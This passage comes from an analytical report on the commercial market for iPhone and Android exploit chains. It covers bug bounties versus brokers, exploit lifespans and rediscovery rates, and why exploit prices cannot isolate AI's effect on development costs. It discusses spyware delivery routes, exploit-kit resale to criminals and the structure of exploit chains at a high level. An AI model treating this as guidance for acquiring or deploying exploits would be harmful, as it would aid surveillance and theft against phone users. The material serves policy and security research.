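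If duplicate reports become common, bounties could be worth much less to researchers than their listed amounts. A $5,000 reward is worth an average of $3,000 to a researcher with a 40 percent chance of reporting the bug second, even if Apple pays every valid first report in full.

Rewards can still affect what brokers pay. A researcher who could get $2 million from Apple has little reason to accept less from a broker, so Apple's reward should keep broker prices for qualifying iPhone chains from falling much below that level. This would hold even if AI made such chains very cheap to build, as long as Apple kept paying. Sellers who can't collect rewards from phone makers could still have to accept less. Google, for example, no longer pays anyone in Russia, and Peter Williams, who stole exploits from his employer, could hardly have claimed a bounty for them.

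Lower rewards could instead send researchers to brokers, as Fitzl warned when Apple cut its Mac rewards. Researchers usually have to choose between a broker and the bounty, because Google's rules generally disqualify a bug that someone has shared with a broker. The incentive to choose a broker is strongest where a maker pays little and AI can cheaply turn the bug into an exploit. For example, Crowdfense buys exploits for Linux flaws like those in OpenAI's run, while Google may pay nothing for such a flaw without proof that it affects Android. Bynario's Mac exploit could have fetched up to $200,000 on the black market if it had gone unreported, according to TechSpot. The company went to Apple, although three of its founders used to work for Hacking Team and would have known which buyers to contact.

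Most of the bugs whose rewards have fallen would be hard to sell to brokers, who want working exploits. A basic Chrome crash or a way around a Mac privacy prompt falls far short of that. Mysk said it would stop reporting bugs to Apple, but it did not say it would start selling them. The researchers most likely to switch to brokers are those who have a strong component of a chain, such as a sandbox escape, but can't build the rest. Apple pays proportionally less for a component than for a complete chain, while a broker may already have the missing parts.

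## How long exploit chains last

A researcher who takes payment in instalments, or a vendor that promises to replace failed exploits, has to guess how long an exploit will keep working. Published lifespans are hard to use because they measure three different periods: from when someone finds a flaw until it becomes public, from the first attack that uses the flaw until the maker releases a patch, or from the patch until nobody uses an unpatched phone.

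These periods can differ by years for the same flaw. An exploit could stay secret for four years in a vendor's reserve, last three months once customers start using it, and then work for another two years on phones whose owners don't update them.

### How long flaws stay secret

The best-known estimate of an exploit's lifespan is 6.9 years, from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the US research institute RAND. Ablon and Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits that a private group had built or bought between 2002 and 2016. They counted an exploit's life from the day the group found the vulnerability until an outsider made it public, usually through a security patch. Only 127 of the exploits had a known starting date and a clear enough status for this analysis.

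The 6.9 years is a mean, although Ellis calls it a median. The median is 5.07 years. A quarter of the exploits became public within about 18 months, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, which raised the mean. About half were still secret when the data ended, so Ablon and Bogart used a statistical model to estimate how long those would last. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the mean is 5.4 to 8.8 years, but a single exploit can easily fall outside that range.

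The 6.9-year estimate is too optimistic for a vendor that has to reach current phones. It leaves out 21 exploits that stopped working on the latest software because programmers had rewritten the code, apparently without noticing the flaw. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working for this reason. Much of the collection also targeted Microsoft software for computers, and all of it predates the phone defences of the past decade.

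Exploits that the group bought from outsiders did not last as long as its own. Of nine such exploits, two stopped working because of rewritten code, and the other seven became public after an average of less than 18 months. The sample is small, but it suggests that spyware vendors that depend on brokers may lose their exploits sooner.

Sellers don't always want exploits to last long. One team said its customers were happy if an exploit lasted at least 12 months. The team preferred its exploits to stop working after about 18 months so that it could sell new ones.

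### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Ablon and Bogart also estimated the rediscovery rate, which is how often an outsider finds and publishes a flaw that the group was keeping secret. If the group removed its dead exploits once a year, it would discard 5.76 percent of its stock in a typical year. The figure is under 1 percent over 90 days and about 40 percent over the full 14 years. Quoting a rediscovery rate without its period can therefore make the risk look very small or very large.

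The 5.76 percent doesn't fit well with the 6.9 years. The survival model assumes that exploits fail at a constant rate. At a constant rate, a mean life of 6.9 years implies that the share failing each year is

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5 percent

That is more than twice as high, partly because 5.76 percent is the median of the yearly figures, so a few years with heavy losses barely affect it. The stock also included exploits that the survival model left out, such as those of uncertain status, which probably lowers the share counted as dead. The higher figure is a better guide to the average risk over several years.

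In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used makers' bug records instead of a private collection. They counted how many of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, had been reported by at least two separate parties.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Share with a duplicate report |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
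| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These rediscovery rates count duplicates only between the first report and the public patch, because researchers have little reason to report a flaw again once it is patched. They are therefore not annual rates, though many people quote them that way. For Android, 13.9 percent of the vulnerabilities had a duplicate within one month and 20.2 percent within three months. A flaw that an exploit seller keeps secret has no patch to end the counting period, so its risk of rediscovery over a full year could be higher.

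On the other hand, flaws that people report to makers are probably easier to find than those that sellers keep. Figures that the bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues support this. Its researchers reported duplicates for 16.9 percent of the most severe bugs and 28.1 percent of those one level down. Experts had also chosen the private group's exploits for attacks, while makers' records include many severe bugs that nobody would choose.

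The 21.9 percent rate for Android may reflect an unusual burst of interest in Stagefright, Android's media library, where several of the duplicates were found. In 2015 researchers revealed that an attacker could take over a phone through Stagefright by sending a media message, without the owner doing anything. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that bug hunters rush to examine code in which someone has just found a flaw, and this probably happened here. The rate is therefore doubtful as an average for Android as a whole, but the Stagefright duplicates were in the kind of code that zero-click attacks use.

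Neither study can detect a rival who finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about spy agencies, whose critics worry most that an adversary will secretly find the same flaw. An exploit buyer would lose exclusivity as soon as a rival found the flaw, but the exploit would keep working until someone caught the rival or told the maker.

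### What the rates mean for a five-part chain

A chain is more fragile than any one of its parts. If each part has a chance *r* of becoming public within a year, the chance that all *n* parts stay secret is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

The table applies this to a chain with five parts, each of which relies on a different flaw.

| Rate for each part | Annual rate | Chance that all five stay secret for a year | Average time until the first becomes public |
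|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, typical yearly loss | 5.8% | 74% | 40 months |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 51% | 18 months |
| Ablon and Bogart, implied by the 6.9-year mean | 13.5% | 48% | 17 months |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 29% | 10 months |

The calculation assumes that the five parts fail independently, all at the same constant rate. It also assumes that whoever finds a flaw reports it, that the chain then stops working immediately, and that nobody captures the chain in an attack or breaks it by rewriting code. It treats the two rates from makers' records as annual, although they are only roughly so. Ablon and Bogart measured exploits, some of which combined several vulnerabilities, so their rates may be slightly too high for a single flaw.

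The weakest assumption is that the flaws in a chain become public independently of one another. If many bug hunters search the same code at once, two flaws in the same media library could become public within weeks of each other. With this kind of clustering, the chain would have more years in which it loses no parts, but a vendor would sometimes have to replace several at once.

Real chains also exploit both popular and obscure code. Ellis expects the best chains to rarely be rediscovered because they rely on unusual logic and obscure components. Suppose two of the five parts are in heavily searched code, each with a 22 percent annual risk of rediscovery, and three are in obscure code, each with a 6 percent risk. The chance that all five stay secret for a year is then 0.78² × 0.94³, or about 51 percent, and the two parts in heavily searched code account for most of the risk.

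This uncertainty makes the monthly cost of access hard to estimate. A vendor that never replaced a part could spread its development cost over 40 months at the lowest rate in the table, but only 10 at the highest.

### Whether AI searches find the same flaws

Ellis argues that AI is making rediscovery more common and treats the 2017 range of 10 to 22 percent as a minimum. The effect on a chain could be large even if AI helped only with popular code. In the mixed example, doubling the rediscovery risk for the two popular parts from 22 to 44 percent would cut the chain's chance of staying secret for a year from 51 to 26 percent.

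The evidence for a higher rate of rediscovery is still indirect. Ellis cites FirmAgent, which used language-model agents to find 140 zero-days in the firmware of internet-connected devices, and CVE-Genie, which reproduced 51 percent of the published vulnerabilities it attempted, for $2.77 each. These results show AI can find and reproduce flaws cheaply, but they don't measure how often two independent searches find the same flaw.

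More direct evidence of rediscovery comes from single cases, such as the WebKit flaw that Apple credited to both OpenAI's tool and a researcher from another team. Vlcek, however, claims that different systems' findings barely overlap, which would suggest that rediscovery is uncommon. Nobody appears to have published a rediscovery rate for 2026 to compare with those from 2017.

Repeating the 2017 method might not settle the question, because faster patching leaves less time for duplicate reports to appear. Suppose a second researcher has a 10 percent chance each month of finding a flaw that someone has already reported. If the maker takes three months to release a patch, about 27 percent of flaws will have a duplicate report. If AI doubles the monthly chance to 20 percent but the maker releases a patch in two weeks, that share falls to about 11 percent. Apple's cap on open reports could hide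 more duplicates, since a researcher who has reached the cap can't submit another report.

A good study would need the date of every report and patch, and a rule for whether a bug counts as rediscovered when two people find it with the same tool. Herr and colleagues counted a bug as rediscovered when Google's fuzzer and an outside researcher both found it, even if they used similar methods. The same rule makes sense for two people using the same language model, because a spyware vendor loses its exploit however the other person found the bug.

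### How long chains last once attackers use them

Using an exploit chain in an attack can expose it, as has happened with some recent phone chains. The exploit developers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart did not believe that customers' attacks had exposed any of their exploits, but they had little way of knowing, because buyers rarely say how they use an exploit.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a chain of six vulnerabilities that worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google first saw it used in early November 2025, when a group targeted people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat page. Google reported the flaws to Apple late that year. Apple patched most of them before iOS 26.3 and the rest in that release. Apple had patched all six by the time Google published its account on 18 March 2026, so the chain lasted less than five months from the first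 attack Google saw.

Its real working life was probably longer. Later in November, the same group added an exploit whose code did not account for iOS 18.7, which Apple had released two months earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group infers that someone may have written the code months before the group acquired or used it.

DarkSword also had several users, each of whom could expose it for the others:

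| Where | User | When Google saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | An unidentified group | November 2025 |
| Turkey | Activity linked to the spyware vendor PARS Defense | November 2025 |
| Malaysia | A different PARS Defense customer | January 2026 |
| Ukraine | A suspected Russian espionage group | December 2025 to March 2026 |

Some took more care than others. PARS Defense's version encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone. The group in Saudi Arabia used a faulty loader that sent the iOS 18.7 exploit to every phone, whatever iOS version it ran. The spyware in the Ukrainian attacks contained developers' comments and full debugging messages. As Smeets warned, one careless client can ruin a shared exploit for every client.

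All these attacks started on a web page, so they are weak evidence of how long a chain delivered by message would last. Attacks through advertisements are weak evidence for the same question. On 19 October 2026, Citizen Lab reported that attackers had used targeted advertisements to infect devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera with spyware made by Candiru. It calls this the first public confirmation of zero-click spyware delivered this way. A company called Discover-Tech helps spyware vendors track and hack devices. Such a delivery service could last longer than any exploit it carries, because patching the flaw doesn't stop the attacker from buying advertisements.

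### Why caught chains are a biased sample

Outsiders usually learn when an exploit chain stopped working only if someone caught it in use. Chains with many users, many targets or careless operators are the most likely to get caught. A government that uses a chain twice a year against two people may never expose it.

Averages based on caught chains are likely to be too short. Suppose investigators catch five out of ten chains, each after six months of use, while the other five have run undetected for two years and still work. The caught chains have an average life of six months, but the average for all ten is at least 15 months. Ablon and Bogart reduced this problem by using private data, which let them include exploits that were still secret. Investigators also tend to date a chain's first use too late, because the first attack they see is rarely the first one that happened.

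The same problem affects counts of zero-days in use. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 75 in 2024, according to Ellis. The count covers all kinds of software. It could also rise without any increase in attacks. If attackers used 250 zero-days in both years and defenders caught 30 percent of them in 2024 but 36 percent in 2025, the totals would be 75 and 90. Google published the 2025 figure in spring 2026, so a comparable total for 2026 probably won't appear until 2027.

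### How Coruna's exploits replaced one another

A captured exploit kit can reveal more than the date of its last attack if it still contains older exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with five complete iPhone chains that together cover every version from iOS 13 to 17.2.1. Five of the kit's 23 exploits gain initial access through WebKit. After the first, each of these five covers a range of versions that starts with the release in which Apple fixed the flaw used by the previous one.

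| Browser exploit | iOS versions | Release that fixed the flaw | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffout | 13 to 15.1.1 | 15.2, December 2021 | 27 months |
| Jacurutu | 15.2 to 15.5 | 15.6, July 2022 | 7 months |
| Bluebird | 15.6 to 16.1.2 | 16.2, December 2022 | 5 months |
| Terrorbird | 16.2 to 16.5.1 | 16.6, July 2023 | 7 months |
| Cassowary | 16.6 to 17.2.1 | 17.3, January 2024 | 6 months |

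If the developers kept the kit working on fully updated iPhones throughout, they needed a new browser exploit about every six months from December 2021. In that case, browser exploits were already short-lived before the AI models that d'Antoine and others expect to shorten their lives.

These periods may not match the exploits' actual lifespans, however. The developers may have written some exploits after Apple fixed the flaws, to reach people with older software, and may have had others ready long before they needed them.

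The kit's exploit for gaining full privileges, Gruber, worked from iOS 15.2 to 17.2.1, while the kit needed four browser exploits to cover the same versions. This is good evidence for Dowd's view that developers replace the parts of a chain separately. It also suggests that the average life of a whole chain is a poor guide to maintenance costs, because a vendor whose browser exploit fails twice a year could still use the same later stage for two years.

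Coruna also shows that public patch records can be incomplete. Google Threat Intelligence Group has not matched 11 of the 23 exploits to an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, though its analysis is continuing. Some bypass mitigations, and makers may not list such weaknesses as vulnerabilities. Apple may also have removed some of the flaws without knowing that attackers were using them. In either case, a researcher who relied on the catalogue would not know that the exploits had existed or when they stopped working.

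### How old exploits reach criminals

Coruna was out of date before anyone outside the exploit trade saw it. In February 2025, Google captured part of it from an attack by a surveillance company's customer. The WebKit exploit Google recovered used a flaw that Apple had patched about 13 months earlier, on 22 January 2024.

The kit then spread to less selective users. In summer 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected iPhone users in a particular area. The same group later used DarkSword. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the kit on many fake finance and cryptocurrency websites. They attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, regardless of location, and searched it for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. In at least one case they used a debugging version,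 which exposed the exploits and their internal names.

Google first saw the kit in a surveillance customer's attack and, about ten months later, in mass crime. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but thinks the kit's spread points to an active market in second-hand exploits. Theft is another possibility, as the Peter Williams case shows. Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that attackers exploited as zero-days in Operation Triangulation, a campaign the security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023. The overlap could be due to a shared supplier, independent discovery, or copying after the flaws became public.

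An exploit can therefore lose most of its value to a government, which usually wants a particular person's phone, and still make money for criminals, who can try it on thousands of phones and rob the owners of the outdated ones. By the end of 2025, Coruna's newest browser exploit had been useless on updated iPhones for almost two years. If 1 percent of the iPhones visiting a fake website still ran vulnerable software, the criminals would need 100 visitors for each phone they could infect, and fake websites can attract that many people cheaply.

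Old exploits can reach carefully chosen targets too. In September 2026, Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* confirmed that NSO Group's spyware had infected the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*, the investigators found signs of infection from December 2025 and January 2026. They believe the attack used a zero-click iMessage exploit that no longer worked as of iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025.

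If they are right, the exploit was still useful eight or nine months after the patch, presumably because the activist's phone ran an older version. That would mean a Pegasus customer doesn't always need a zero-day, even for a zero-click attack. Using an old exploit where it still works also saves newer ones for targets who install updates. The date of the exploit's first use is unknown, so this case doesn't show how long it lasted before the patch.

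Once a manufacturer stops updating a phone, an exploit that works on it keeps working until the owner replaces the phone. Ablon and Bogart found 13 exploits for products whose makers had stopped issuing updates, and called the vulnerabilities behind them "immortal".

Lockdown Mode can protect a phone before a patch exists. Ellis cites Citizen Lab's finding that Lockdown Mode blocked an NSO chain in 2022. Coruna doesn't attack a phone that is in Lockdown Mode or whose owner is browsing privately. Skipping these phones means fewer infections, but it may help the exploits last longer, because people who turn on Lockdown Mode are more likely to have an expert examine a suspicious crash.

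AI could make the period after a patch more valuable to attackers if it lets them build exploits for flaws that Apple has just fixed, the approach that Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki describe. CVE-Genie's results suggest that reproducing a published flaw can cost very little, although turning it into a working iPhone exploit is much harder. The time people take to update their phones matters more to an attacker who can do both than how long the flaw stayed secret.

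## Why prices and lifespans cannot isolate the effect of AI

If a government pays less for an iPhone chain in 2027 than it did in 2025, AI may have made the chain cheaper to build. But the government may also have found an alternative, or expected the chain to stop working sooner. Any of these could lower the price, so the price alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Economists call this the identification problem.

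### How a price can hide a fall in costs

Suppose six governments each want their own chain and would pay at most $10 million, $8 million, $7 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million. Three vendors can each build one chain a year for $3 million. The governments bid against one another until the fourth-highest bidder drops out at $6 million, so the three chains sell for about that much each. Then AI cuts the cost of building a chain to $1 million.

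| Situation | Chains sold | Price of each | Vendor's profit on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3 | $6 million | $3 million |
| AI, with the same vendors and governments | 3 | $6 million | $5 million |
| AI, and two more governments that would pay $12 million and $9 million | 3 | $8 million | $7 million |
| AI, and two more vendors | 5 | $2 million | $1 million |
| AI, with both the new governments and the new vendors | 5 | $6 million | $5 million |

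In the last row, the price is back where it started, although each chain costs a third as much to build and governments own two more of them. Someone who saw only the price would conclude that AI had changed nothing. The number of chains sold would show that supply had grown, but not why.

A lower price doesn't prove that costs have fallen, either. *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (2020), a theoretical paper, treats an exploit as worthless once defenders learn of the flaw, and attributes high prices to how long they usually take to do so. If AI halved that time, each government in the example might pay only half as much. The price would then fall from $6 million to $3 million even if chains were no cheaper to build.

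People in the trade often ignore this problem and treat a price as a measure of difficulty. Vlcek argues that if AI were making discovery a commodity, the new supply would push prices down. But in the third row of the table, the price rises while the cost falls by two thirds. Ellis takes Apple's higher bounties as a sign that attacks now cost more to develop. When Tsyrklevich analysed Hacking Team's purchases in 2015, he warned against such inferences, because developers have a reason to quote high prices and some buyers negotiate badly.

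### What else changed at the same time

Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement in September 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Any comparison of prices from mid-2025 and mid-2026 includes the effects of all three.

Stronger defences raise the cost of building an exploit chain. Google Cloud reports that spyware vendors expanded their chains in 2025 to get past newer defences. If a new defence doubles the work of building a chain and AI halves that work, the cost stays the same even though AI has had a large effect.

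Demand has also been growing. Roberts and Schroeder, in *Makings of the Market*, describe how hacking capabilities that a handful of states once developed for themselves are now sold to a widening range of buyers. Ellis thinks growing demand explains why spyware vendors are expanding even though phones are harder to attack, because their customers are paying the higher costs.

Sanctions can move prices in either direction. A sanctioned broker may have to pay researchers more for the added risk, while other brokers have one less competitor and can pay less. Governments also restrict supply. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) traces China's reshaping of its zero-day market back to 2016, and Ellis notes that Chinese rules now route newly found vulnerabilities to a government ministry within 48 hours.

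China's Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest, shows how much politics can affect a published price. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, its total prizes fell about 93 percent, from $1.88 million in 2021 to about $140,000 in 2023, and were about the same in 2026. The contest had become much more secretive, and China's police ministry ran the 2026 event, so the smaller prizes are not evidence that the targets had become easier to hack.

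Cheaper substitutes reduce what buyers will pay for a zero-day. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* found that buyers on criminal forums typically offered $2,000 for an exploit of a known flaw and more than $10,000 for a zero-day. Smeets wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that even mature government cyber commands rely mainly on known exploits. If AI makes it easier to attack unpatched phones, some governments may stop buying zero-day chains, and the price of those chains could fall even though they are no easier to build.

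### Chains that nobody sells

A chain that a spyware vendor or a state builds for itself has a development cost but no sale price. *Confirmed Historical Prices* found no confirmed exploit purchase by Iran or North Korea. It reports that Microsoft and Google believe North Korean hackers developed their own 2024 chain against Chrome and Windows.

AI could make this gap in the record larger and bias the prices that remain. Suppose a vendor buys ten exploits a year, five easy ones at $500,000 each and five hard ones at $1.5 million each. If AI lets the vendor's own staff build the easy ones, the average price it pays rises from $1 million to $1.5 million, while its total bill falls from $10 million to $7.5 million. A price series would show exploits getting more expensive only because the cheap ones had dropped out of it.

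Budgets can't replace the missing data unless we also know what the money bought. A leaked document shows that the US National Security Agency had $25.1 million for secret purchases of software vulnerabilities in 2013. *Confirmed Historical Prices* gives the going rate as $40,000 to $250,000 per exploit, so the agency could have bought between 100 and about 600 exploits.

### What Zerodium's price cuts revealed

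When Zerodium cut its one-click iPhone offer by a third in September 2019, it said only that it was acting "in accordance with market trends" (Paganini), so observers had to guess at the cause. CyberScoop's *Zerodium offers $2.5 million for Android zero-days, in keeping with market rates* quotes Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who studies Apple devices. He said that either demand had fallen because government agencies and companies were finding their own bugs, or supply had risen. He guessed that supply had risen.

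The same day, Zerodium raised its offers for Android chains and for zero-click attacks on messaging apps. It would probably have cut these offers if governments had lost interest in hacking phones. But a switch by customers from one-click to zero-click attacks could have produced the same pattern of price changes, with no change in supply.

Quantities can help distinguish these explanations, because in a glut, sellers offer more chains as the price falls. In Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market*, Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said the company was receiving so many iOS exploits that it had begun to refuse some. Crowdfense's director, Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, agreed that more iPhone chains were for sale but said that not all were "intelligence-grade". Both brokers benefit if researchers expect lower prices, and each saw only part of the market. Still,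 their accounts agree, so an observer could reasonably have concluded that the supply of one-click chains had grown.

The reason the supply of iOS exploits had grown was much harder to establish. In May 2020 Zerodium went further and stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit, including Safari exploits and sandbox escapes, for two to three months. SecurityWeek's *Increased Focus on iOS Hacking Leads to Drop in Exploit Prices* reported several explanations from people in the trade: more researchers had turned to iOS, public jailbreaks (tools for removing Apple's restrictions) made it easier to study, and Apple's bounty programme had attracted attention. AppleInsider's *Software 'bug broker' Zerodium to stop buying iOS exploits due to oversupply* added that researchers had spare time during the pandemic lockdowns and that iOS 13 was unusually buggy.

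Bekrar said that Android submissions had stayed stable. This weakens the lockdown explanation, because lockdowns would have given Android researchers more time as well. Comparing iPhones with Android can't separate the other causes, which all applied mainly to iPhones.

Zuk Avraham, who founded two phone security firms, offered another explanation. He said researchers were selling exploits quickly because they expected Apple's next chip, the A14, to include memory tagging. Apple did not introduce its memory-tagging defense, Memory Integrity Enforcement, until the A19, five years later, so a mistaken expectation may have helped lower prices. Sellers who now expect AI to find their bugs could also rush to sell, which would lower prices even if AI had not saved anyone any work.

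Zerodium left its zero-click prices unchanged in May 2020 because, Bekrar said, only a few such exploits became available each year. This is a precedent for the scarcity view, since a glut of components didn't immediately make zero-click chains cheaper. But Bekrar said the prices were unchanged "for now".

### What academic price studies can measure

The 2022 study by Dellago, Simpson and Woods found that brokers' top published offers rose by about 44 percent a year, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices*. Such growth rates depend heavily on which offers a researcher compares. Top iPhone offers rose by more than 35 percent a year between Zerodium's first price list in 2015 and Crowdfense's 2024 list, but by 15 percent a year across Crowdfense's lists from 2018 onward.

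Some people in the exploit trade think little of this research. In a newsletter, the grugq (2022), the broker in the 2012 iPhone sale, mocked an analysis of Zerodium's price lists and joked that papers like it involve "a lot of monkeys and dartboards". He gave no detailed criticism, but the price lists do omit how many exploits Zerodium bought.

Other published prices are estimates. VulDB calculates its *Exploit Prices* with an algorithm that uses each vulnerability's technical details. Its developers adjust the algorithm when its results differ from sources such as news reports and broker price lists. Checking broker offers against VulDB's estimates would therefore partly mean comparing those offers with themselves.

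Luca Allodi obtained better data by joining a Russian criminal market and reading its records. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) covers 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities, traded between July 2010 and April 2017. Because Allodi could see the trades, he could compare prices with later attacks, and he found that vulnerabilities with more market activity were more likely to be exploited. The goods were very different from zero-click chains, since most of the trade concerned vulnerabilities that were already public.

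Nobody seems to have done the same for phone chains. *The Zero-Click Marketplace* (2025) is qualitative and draws on journalism and forensic reports. The Atlantic Council interviewed anonymous brokers and researchers in autumn 2025. Such interviews are a good way to learn how deals work, but these took place before the models most relevant here existed.

### Which observations would separate the three views

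All three views are consistent with AI finding many more bugs at lower cost, and with broker offers staying the same for a year or more. The table lists more informative observations alongside the offers.

| Observation | If chains get cheaper | If working chains stay scarce | If exploits expire sooner | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker offers | Fall, perhaps after a long delay | Hold steady or rise | Swing up and down | Very little, since steady offers fit all three |
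| Prices paid for similar chains | Fall | Hold steady or rise | May fall per chain but not per month of access | A lasting fall counts against scarcity |
| Sellers able to build current chains | Increase, including small newcomers | Stay few | Teams replace individuals | Many newcomers would favour cheaper chains over scarcity |
| Chains in use | Increase | Change little | Increase, each for a shorter time | A clear increase counts against scarcity |
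| Lifespan | May shorten because buyers take less care | Changes little | Shortens because others find the same bugs | Shorter lives favour early expiry only if rediscovery is the cause |

The best evidence that AI had made phone hacking cheaper would be a fall in the price of a month's access together with a rise in the number of capable sellers. A chain could sell for less because buyers expect it to stop working sooner, but that alone would not make a month of access cheaper.

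The views can also be right about different products. One-click browser chains could become cheap while zero-click chains stay scarce, and both kinds of chain could stop working sooner.

### The missing records

Dated sales records, broken down by component, would be the most useful addition. Each record would need the price, the phones and software versions covered, and the terms on exclusivity and replacement. Researchers could then compare the prices of exploits for components that AI searches well, such as browsers, with the prices of exploits for closed media decoders. If only the browser exploits became cheaper, a general cause such as new government buyers would be unlikely to explain the drop. A mitigation that protected only browsers or only decoders could still distort the comparison.

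Labour hours for each chain would measure costs directly, regardless of what buyers would pay. They would have to include time spent on bugs and exploits that came to nothing. Pesoli and colleagues want reports on AI bug-finding to include the cost of failed runs, the hours spent checking results, and the work of building tools around the model. The same list would suit exploit development. An experiment could isolate AI's contribution by giving the same phone bugs to similar teams, some with AI and some without, and comparing the hours they needed.

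The third gap concerns how long a vendor takes to replace an exploit after a patch. Beer (2019), of Google Project Zero, gives a rare example. Attackers who infected iPhones through hacked websites used five chains, with 14 vulnerabilities in all, between September 2016 and January 2019. Beer's timeline of the iOS versions they could attack has only one break, the 15 weeks from 12 December 2016 to 27 March 2017. If similar groups now recovered from patches within days, AI would be a plausible reason. But a group with a spare chain would show no break even if the spare had taken a year to build, so the records would also have to include the date work began on each replacement.

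Exploit developers hold most of this information and have good reasons to keep it secret. They have occasionally shared some of it. For example, a private group gave Ablon and Bogart the data for their study of exploit lifespans. Data from a similar agreement for 2024 to 2027 would cover work from before and after the strongest models appeared.
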